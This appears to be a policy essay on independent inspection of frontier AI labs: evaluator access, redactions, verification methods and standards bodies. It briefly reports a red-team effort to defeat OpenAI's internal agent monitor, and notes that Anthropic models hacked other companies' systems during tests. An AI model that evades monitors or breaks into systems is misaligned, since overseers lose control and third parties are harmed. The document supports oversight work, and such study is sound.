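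- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It can choose its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, which the two had only provisionally agreed, would test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.
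- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | People and time | What the outsiders can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | One-month assessment period | Top internal models, chains of thought, information on internal use and monitoring | Companies could leave silently |
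| Anthropic with METR | Six people | Internal systems, roughly as the company's risk teams can | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic with SecureBio | A review of one chapter | Evidence on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring, some staff | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold items |
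| OpenAI with METR | Two assessments, one provisional | Checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records from one run | The first phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI with Transluce | One assessment | Tests of model behaviour after the main training | One set of tests |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Embedded researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

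The stated terms of Anthropic's programme with METR give broader access than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's go deeper in some respects. OpenAI says its assessors may see source code and training data where a task requires them, while Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits. An inspector looking for the cause of one strange behaviour might prefer OpenAI's terms, but Anthropic's would be better for finding a problem that nobody has yet described.

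Both programmes include parts of level 2 as Brundage and colleagues define it, but neither reaches level 3, which would require the authority to examine any system or decision.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Dispute over the assessors' access began as soon as OpenAI announced its agreements with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the access was very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

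Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who wanted to report that her manager had switched off an alarm would therefore have to let OpenAI know she was talking to Apollo. INPO protects its conversations with plant staff from outsiders because it believes people would otherwise hold back, and an employee has even more reason to hold back when her own employer is involved.

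Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, said the company was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may have had a grievance, but he knew better than most outsiders what the investigators had needed.

OpenAI responded that the programme was at an early stage and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list and could ask the company to confirm things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. ITPro reported that the company also linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which it had promised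 independent assessment of its safety controls.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme plausibly met that agreement. He praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, and concluded that the terms fell short of it.

He is right about the pledge, because the programme is a set of specific assessments and Altman promised something else. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without permission and follow a problem from one team to another, but Apollo's evaluators can't. The programme may still produce valuable findings, since six skilled people with four clear questions could learn more than six people looking around a large company without set questions.

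### How much can six people inspect?

Some security specialists doubted that even Anthropic's terms would achieve much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Krell replied that bank examiners work in teams, rotate their staff and follow processes established over decades. Six people with employee-level access would also receive the large volume of documents that employees do, and would spend most of their time keeping up.

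A rough comparison with the nuclear industry helps to test this. Suppose one of INPO's largest teams, of 18 to 25 people, kept to the Prairie Island schedule, with everyone working for two weeks and five people returning for a third. The visit would take:

18 × 2 + 5 = 41 person-weeks, up to 25 × 2 + 5 = 55 person-weeks

The closest AI equivalent is an assessment that METR carried out at Anthropic, separately from the embedded programme, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It ran for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A team of four or five working full-time would have put in 44 or 55 person-weeks, matching the effort of a large INPO visit.

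However, the two teams would have covered very different ranges of subjects. INPO's evaluators examine more than a dozen areas of a plant. METR focused on a few questions about the pace of research and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If an inspection covered twelve subjects and each needed 44 person-weeks, it would take 528 person-weeks, or eleven people working for a 48-week year. METR's six embedded staff could supply 288 person-weeks in that year, enough for six or seven subjects.

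By this estimate, Krell is right that six people can't inspect everything, but they could inspect a good deal if they chose their subjects well. Twelve is a guess, though, and inspecting security or monitoring may take far more work than inspecting the pace of research did.

INPO's inspectors also get more done in each week of an inspection because they have monthly plant data and written objectives. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the assessment, which suggests that the team spent part of its time learning what to ask.

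INPO's practice of borrowing evaluators from other plants would be much harder to copy in AI. A power company gives little away by letting another company's engineer look at its control room, but an OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. AI inspection bodies would probably have to hire and train their own experts, in competition with the companies they inspect.

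Software could help inspectors with the volume of documents. METR has already used it on GPT-5's reasoning, and an AI model could search millions of log entries for the few that a person should read. But inspectors who rely on an AI model to find bad behaviour by AI have to test it by planting faults for it to find, as they might test a human inspector.

### How would inspectors know what they weren't shown?

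An AI developer could leave an entire model off the list it gives its inspectors. The omission could be unintentional, because a large company may not have a complete list of its models. This is less of a problem for boiler inspectors, who can see how many boilers a laundry has, or for INPO, because a nuclear reactor can't be hidden.

Inspectors can start by asking the developer questions. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR before the release of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. A checklist helps catch what a company has forgotten, because someone there has to check each item, but it is much less effective against dishonesty.

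Random sampling is better because the company can't choose which records the inspector reads. Suppose staff have switched off an alarm in 1% of a developer's internal deployments, and the inspector checks 300 chosen at random from a long list. Then:

chance of missing every bad one = (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 5%

That is a good result for a modest amount of work. But if the company left the bad deployments off the list, the inspector will miss them all, however many records she samples. She needs another way to check whether the list is complete.

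Brundage and colleagues suggest counting the computing power. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and the chips are expensive enough for a company to keep track of them. An inspector could therefore work out:

unexplained computing = computing available − computing recorded for known work

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The company's records of training, research, customer use and idle time add up to 205 million. The missing 11 million might be bad bookkeeping, but they would also be enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period, which could hide a serious training run. The gap wouldn't prove that anything was hidden, but the inspector would know to ask about it.

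Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons, compares the material a plant should contain with what its inspectors measure. Measurement error limits this method too. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but at a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kilograms.

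The agency learned in Iraq that checking declared material wasn't enough. Its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear site at Tuwaitha during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. Their findings about the declared material were accurate, but they had wrongly generalised from them to the whole country.

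The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts combine the state's declarations and the agency's inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and environmental samples. They work out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon and the steps each route would require. They then look for signs of those steps and for disagreements between sources.

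In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated several operations over several years. The inspectors concluded from this, without seeing the missing material, that there was probably more plutonium than the government had declared.

Brundage and colleagues base their highest level on arms control verification, partly because they think the United States and China might one day need to verify an agreement on AI. Inspectors could borrow the IAEA's method of evaluation long before any such agreement. They would begin by listing the ways a developer could end up running a dangerous model without proper safeguards. For example, researchers might label a large training run as a small experiment, or a team might give an untested model access to the company's code.

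The inspectors would then work out what evidence each route would leave. The mislabelled training run would use electricity and chips, and somebody would have had to approve its budget. The untested model would appear in access logs and perhaps in complaints from engineers. The inspectors could compare these traces with the company's own account and with outside evidence such as chip purchases, job advertisements and published research.

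METR has done something like this on a small scale. It compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated how much research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic supplied both versions, so the comparison depended on its cooperation.

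The method would work less well for AI than for plutonium. Anyone with access can copy a model's weights in hours, and copying leaves no physical residue. A developer can also make a dangerous change with very little computing, for example by removing a trained model's refusals, which counting chips would not reveal. Most evidence of such acts would be in messages and people's memories, so private interviews are especially important. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers would also help.

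Developers can also refuse to give inspectors access. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company does this without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts. North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two sites that might have resolved questions about its plutonium, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the United Nations Security Council. By contrast, if Anthropic refused to give METR access to a model, METR could only tell the public.

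## What keeps inspectors' findings from the public?

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's private data, and Anthropic decided how much of it METR could publish. In its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR said Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers saw little of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, but a good reason to keep a fact from a rival may not justify keeping it from an inspector or a government.

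### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. That comes to about 28 person-weeks, or between half and two-thirds of a large INPO visit. At that rate, METR's six embedded evaluators could cover about ten such subjects a year, rather than the six or seven implied by a larger team. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

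Anthropic showed METR a great deal. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, past gains in training efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about fifteen interviews with important staff, covering a wide range of agreed topics but not the most sensitive ones. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject met METR often and helped with the analysis.

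In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Dropping a check can hide more than a redaction does, because it keeps the inspector from finding anything. METR was, however, free to tell readers that the check had been dropped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

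Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

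acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rose by 19. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That estimate might be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

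METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that's right and the causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the published version describes what METR saw but couldn't discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The published version also omits the detailed description of the data.

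According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, whereas if Anthropic had hidden one unambiguous number, they would only have to trust METR to have copied it correctly. METR accepted that the report didn't achieve transparency about its evidence, and complained that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

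The public figures alone are consistent with almost no acceleration (a factor of 1.1) or with nearly a tripling. So METR's confidence that the true factor is around two depends partly on things nobody else can check.

There are reasons to believe METR anyway. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and people rarely distort evidence to support a conclusion that surprises them. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Anthropic's agreement is weaker support. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well welcome the claim that its products are improving twice as fast.

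McCandlish defended the redactions in a post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

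The roadmap argument is good but limited. If faster progress is dangerous, a safety report would defeat its purpose by teaching every developer how to achieve it. Anthropic let METR publish how fast its progress was but withheld most of the explanation, which is at least a coherent distinction. It also let METR use the scores of new unreleased models, which raised the estimate to 1.9 from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

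Outsiders need to know the causes to judge what will happen next. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it wasn't confident of this. A reader who wants to know whether two will become four has only that statement to go on.

McCandlish also said the assessment is separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. The assessment therefore shows what Anthropic did under an older arrangement, and METR's embedded team may be able to publish more.

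### Two versions of one risk report

METR also published a review on 5 November of Anthropic's public statement in August about AI speeding up its research. The statement appeared in a 186-page risk report covering February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

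METR had read the private version too. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

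Since 1.97 is less than two, Anthropic's public statement was arguably true. But few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the company thought it might already have passed that point. This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking as one of the assessment's authors, wrote after reading it that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already.

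The reasons McCandlish later gave for redacting METR's assessment wouldn't excuse this omission. Anthropic could have published its doubt about whether its speed-up was slightly below or slightly above two. Doing so wouldn't have revealed any method or helped a rival train a model faster.

Anthropic's control over the evidence also didn't stop METR from publishing an unfavourable verdict. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. An inspector who can publish only a verdict can still embarrass a company, but readers may struggle to tell which side is right.

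### Who should be kept from what

There are several reasons for secrecy, and each applies to some audiences more than others. This table shows roughly whether each one justifies withholding information.

| Reason for secrecy | From the inspector? | From other developers? | From government? | From the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but not the conclusions |
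| Methods that speed up AI research | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Details that help attackers | No | Not if they may have the same flaw | No | Until someone fixes the flaw |
| Customer data | Usually names only | Yes | Yes, without proper legal authority | Yes |
| Legal privilege | Yes for advice, no for facts | Yes for advice | Usually yes for advice | Yes for advice |
| Fear of liability | No | No | No | Rarely |
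| Staff's fear of reprisal | No | Names only | Names only | Names only |

**Trade secrets** are the most familiar reason. A rival that learned how Anthropic trains its models could save months of work, so it's fair to keep those methods out of a published report. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

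Private interviews would not work with a company employee in the room. The ban on working at two companies could be reasonable if it applied to individuals, since METR could send different people to each. If it applied to organisations, it would stop inspectors from comparing companies, which is how Hartford's inspectors learned which boiler faults were common.

METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). Still, the developers' fear has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive.

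Governments routinely hold companies' trade secrets. Drug companies must show regulators how they make their medicines, and a US official who leaks such a secret commits a crime. An AI developer could reasonably insist on secure premises and a short list of readers, but the need for these precautions doesn't justify refusing to share the information.

**Methods that speed up AI research** are usually trade secrets too, but the argument for withholding them is that this protects everyone, not just the company that owns them. That argument would still apply if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. The obvious people to tell are officials who might need to act on the acceleration. However, a government that wanted to win an AI race might instead pass the method on to favoured companies. This is a serious objection to sharing it widely within a state, but a weaker objection to letting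 a few safety officials read it.

**Details that help attackers** should be withheld only temporarily. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Publishing these immediately would have helped anyone hoping to evade the monitor, possibly including an AI model that had read about them. But other developers run similar monitors, which may have similar weaknesses that would go unfixed if the details were kept from them. INPO solves the same problem by sending its warnings to every plant.

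Protecting **customer data** is a stronger reason for withholding findings. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies paste in confidential documents. Anthropic's terms bar METR's embedded team from seeing any customer data, which seems too strict. An inspector checking whether a filter catches people seeking help with a biological weapon has to read some of the conversations it let through. She could choose a random sample and have software remove the names before she sees it.

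The government has a weaker claim than an inspector to see samples of customers' data. If officials could read in an inspector's files what they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, customers would have good reason to object to inspection. An inspection body would have to promise not to share the samples unless a court ordered it to.

**Legal privilege** protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers when it seeks legal advice. Showing that advice to an outsider can end the protection, so a developer has a sound reason to withhold it even from an inspector it trusts. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an engineer switches off an alarm, the company can't make that fact privileged by telling its lawyer about it.

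Companies can blur this distinction by having their lawyers run the whole investigation. American firms often do so after a data breach, hoping to shield the technical findings from a lawsuit, but it doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, partly because the bank would have needed one anyway for business reasons. A contract with an inspection body could avoid this problem by guaranteeing access to the original logs and the engineers, whatever the lawyers had written about them.

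**Fear of liability** is understandable now that California has sued OpenAI. Any candid sentence in an inspector's report could be quoted in court. If a company sells shares, its investors may also sue when the report contradicts what the company told them.

Still, this is a poor reason to hide anything from an inspector, and only a slightly better reason to hide it from the public. People harmed by an AI agent need the facts most. American aviation has a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions about the cause, but the law bars lawyers from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so they have to prove the cause independently. The public gets the explanation, and the airline has less reason to obstruct investigators.

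**Staff's fear of reprisal** is an unusual reason to withhold findings because the source's identity must be hidden mainly from the employer. An engineer may be happy for inspectors, regulators and the public to know that her team ignored alarms, as long as her manager can't tell that she revealed it. Removing her name may not be enough if only three people could have known.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety makes this fear easier to understand. One of them was Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation. His later dispute with OpenAI over evaluators' access doesn't establish why it dismissed him, and a company can have good grounds for dismissing a safety employee. But even without proof of a reprisal, colleagues deciding how much to tell an evaluator can see that a man who worked closely with outside investigators lost his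 job, and some will say less.

### What the contracts allow

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

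Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

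Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, though it had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The terms that emerged later are closer to the companies' account. The sources may have described an opening position, or the companies may have softened their position after evaluators objected.

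| Arrangement | What the company can do to the text | What protects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Withhold consent to publish confidential facts | METR controls the public report and adds a statement about redactions |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | METR controls its main conclusions, and can disclose whether they depend on redacted evidence |
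| Anthropic with evaluators it knows | Little, by Anthropic's account | Evaluators decide their conclusions and what to publish |
| Anthropic with new evaluators | Comment on reports and approve them | The prospect of more freedom later |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence | A finding's being unfavourable isn't sufficient grounds, and Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |

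Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, is the most precise about grounds for redaction. Apollo will publish two reports, each covering the questions Apollo couldn't assess as well as those it could. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding makes it look bad. The rule is useful, but an unfavourable finding will often contain something confidential, and OpenAI can then object to it on that ground.

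The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI could argue that this rule protects accuracy, since one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a journalist would also look for a second source. But suppose a technician tells Apollo that his team ignores one of the monitor's alarms at weekends. To get an attestation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and OpenAI might easily work out who had said it. If Apollo protects the technician by not asking, and finds no log to confirm his story, it has to leave the story out, and readers won't even see that OpenAI refused to attest to it, because it was never asked.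 The rule would be much safer if Apollo could attribute a claim to "an employee", mark it as unconfirmed, and print OpenAI's denial beside it.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

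METR also acknowledged that, in its four-company pilot, it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions because it needed good relations with the companies, and that in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but even a complete record of what companies cut would miss what evaluators decided not to write.

### A log of redactions, and someone to check it

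The easiest remedy is to publish a list of every cut a company has made to an inspector's report. An entry might read, "Eleven lines on progress in training algorithms, removed because they could help rivals; our conclusion about bottlenecks depends on them." Readers would then know to treat that conclusion with caution, even without seeing the eleven lines.

METR has come close to doing this. After its report on GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what OpenAI had cut. METR's Lucas Sato listed details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and said none of it affected METR's conclusions. The table in the November assessment is a fuller version of the same idea. A standard format would let readers compare companies, and a developer that removed forty passages when its rival removed four would be expected to explain the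 difference.

Some redactions are hard to log. METR found that it couldn't clearly describe certain passages without revealing what Anthropic had told it to hide. A log also can't show whether a redaction was justified. The company that benefits from a redaction decides whether to make it, and METR's only real recourse is to complain, which it thinks could lead to it losing access in future.

**A neutral arbiter** could read both versions and rule on the disputed passages. When people sue for government documents, judges can likewise read the withheld pages in private before deciding whether the agency must release them. An arbiter for AI would need to know the field well enough to distinguish information that would speed up AI progress from information that would only embarrass the developer. Most people with that knowledge work for a developer, used to, or hope to. A panel of three, such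 as a retired researcher, a security specialist and a judge, might be both knowledgeable and neutral enough.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, so a panel reviewing the redactions could probably read it and hear both sides within a week or two. The panel wouldn't need the power to overrule the company. If it announced that nine of thirty redactions were unnecessary, for example, the company would have to restore the text or explain publicly why it disagreed.

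METR has occasionally been in a position to judge whether a company's cuts to its own documents were justified. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR drafts of the report both with and without redactions. But when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which relied substantially on unpublished evidence, it didn't examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. METR also can't be neutral about cuts to its own reports.

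An arbiter might well have sided with Anthropic on most of the November redactions, but readers would then have had a better reason to accept them than the company's word. The arbiter might also have suggested a compromise, such as withholding each hidden measure's name and units but publishing how fast it had grown, so that readers could see whether the measures agreed.

### Telling the government first

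A developer could send the government the full report and publish only a redacted version. This would answer the roadmap argument, since officials don't train rival models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

In the United States, a company that voluntarily gave a government agency its unredacted report on AI research would risk less public exposure than it might fear, because the appeals court ruling that kept INPO's reports secret would probably cover that report too. But an agency that has read the secret version may feel less need to inform the public, just as the nuclear regulator dropped some public notices once INPO had warned the plants.

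Someone in government would also have to read the report and be willing to act on it. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so officials might do nothing about a report that disturbed METR. Sending it to more than one body, such as a congressional committee and an agency with technical staff, would reduce that risk, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

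### Publishing later

Many secrets lose their value with time. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The delay protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the problem forever.

METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring followed a similar timetable, though perhaps not deliberately. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July and published on 22 October, 93 days later. By then OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified this. That is a gap in the arrangement, because the delay is useful only if somebody checks the fixes before the details are published.

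Delaying release works less well for evidence about the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before, a one-year delay covers as much progress as two years used to bring. By late 2027, the hidden parts of METR's report could be mainly of historical interest.

A shorter default would be better. A company could keep a passage secret for six months and then have to convince the arbiter that it still needed to. The arbiter would renew secrecy several times for some training methods, but probably wouldn't renew it at all for a forecast about a model that customers were already using.

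### Reporting without blame

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after the controller cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

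The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. It soon recognised that pilots would be wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The scheme still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong.
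2. NASA's analysts read it, and may telephone the person for more detail.
3. They remove anything that identifies the person and return the part of the form with the name on it, which serves as proof of having reported.
4. They warn the industry about urgent hazards and put the anonymous account in a public database.
5. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but generally waives the penalty, as long as the pilot reported within ten days and hadn't broken the rule deliberately.

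The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Within those limits, pilots have a selfish reason to report their own violations, because doing so may let them keep their licences.

A neutral body could take reports from AI engineers about alarms that nobody read or tests that a team skipped. This would suit the near misses that teach the most and that companies have the least reason to publish. The body could also see when several developers had made the same mistake, even if none of them knew about the others.

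AI engineers would need a different kind of protection, however. The FAA can make its promise because it is the one that punishes pilots. No agency licenses AI engineers. They mainly fear losing their jobs, and a neutral body can't promise that their employer won't fire them. Developers would have to agree by contract not to retaliate, or a legislature would have to forbid retaliation.

Anonymity is also harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of airliner into the same airports, so an account without names could come from any of them. If an account describes a strange event in the largest training run at one of a handful of companies, every researcher there will know which run it was, and many will guess who wrote it. The neutral body could wait for several similar reports and describe them together, but with so few frontier developers it might wait a long time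 while the flaw remained. It would do better to warn the other developers at once, in general terms, and publish the detailed account later.

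## Who would turn findings into standards for AI?

When a neutral body warns other developers about a fault, each of them still has to decide how to respond, and the next inspector has no definite requirement to check until someone writes one. A committee of engineers turned findings into requirements for boilers, and INPO does so for nuclear plants. Several organisations could do it for frontier AI, but none yet has both an established process for writing standards and good knowledge of what happens inside developers.

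### The organisations that already exist

**ISO and IEC** published the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Experts from companies, universities and governments draft such standards in committee, and national standards bodies vote on them. This one covers how a company manages AI, and requires it to write a policy, assess the risks of its systems, make somebody responsible for them, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier can check this, but the standard doesn't limit what a model may do or prescribe any tests.

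Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO 42001 certificate. Some of its models later hacked into three companies' systems during tests. The certifier may still have done its job, because a company can have a good procedure for assessing risks and still overlook one. Outside certification of chemical companies had the same weakness.

**The European committees**, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to support the European Union's AI Act. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, the law presumes that the company meets the matching legal duty. In 2023, the Commission asked for the first batch by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. Their work mostly concerns AI products in sensitive uses, such as hiring. For the most capable general models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted.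 Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to have a larger role. They argue that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

**Government institutes** in Britain and the United States, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release by agreement with the developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long experience of working out how to measure things. But neither institute can require a developer to do anything. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because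 he had once worked for Anthropic. If former employees of developers can't run CAISI, it will struggle to find a director who knows how developers work.

In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI nevertheless says it wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen CAISI to do so. The two institutes also belong to an international network, which began in November 2024 with ten members and runs joint tests so that members can compare methods. This is useful groundwork for a standard, but the network cannot impose one.

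A government can also write the requirements itself. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for frontier developers, with a new regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and respond when the standards change. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet published a draft law, set a starting date or defined which companies the law would cover.

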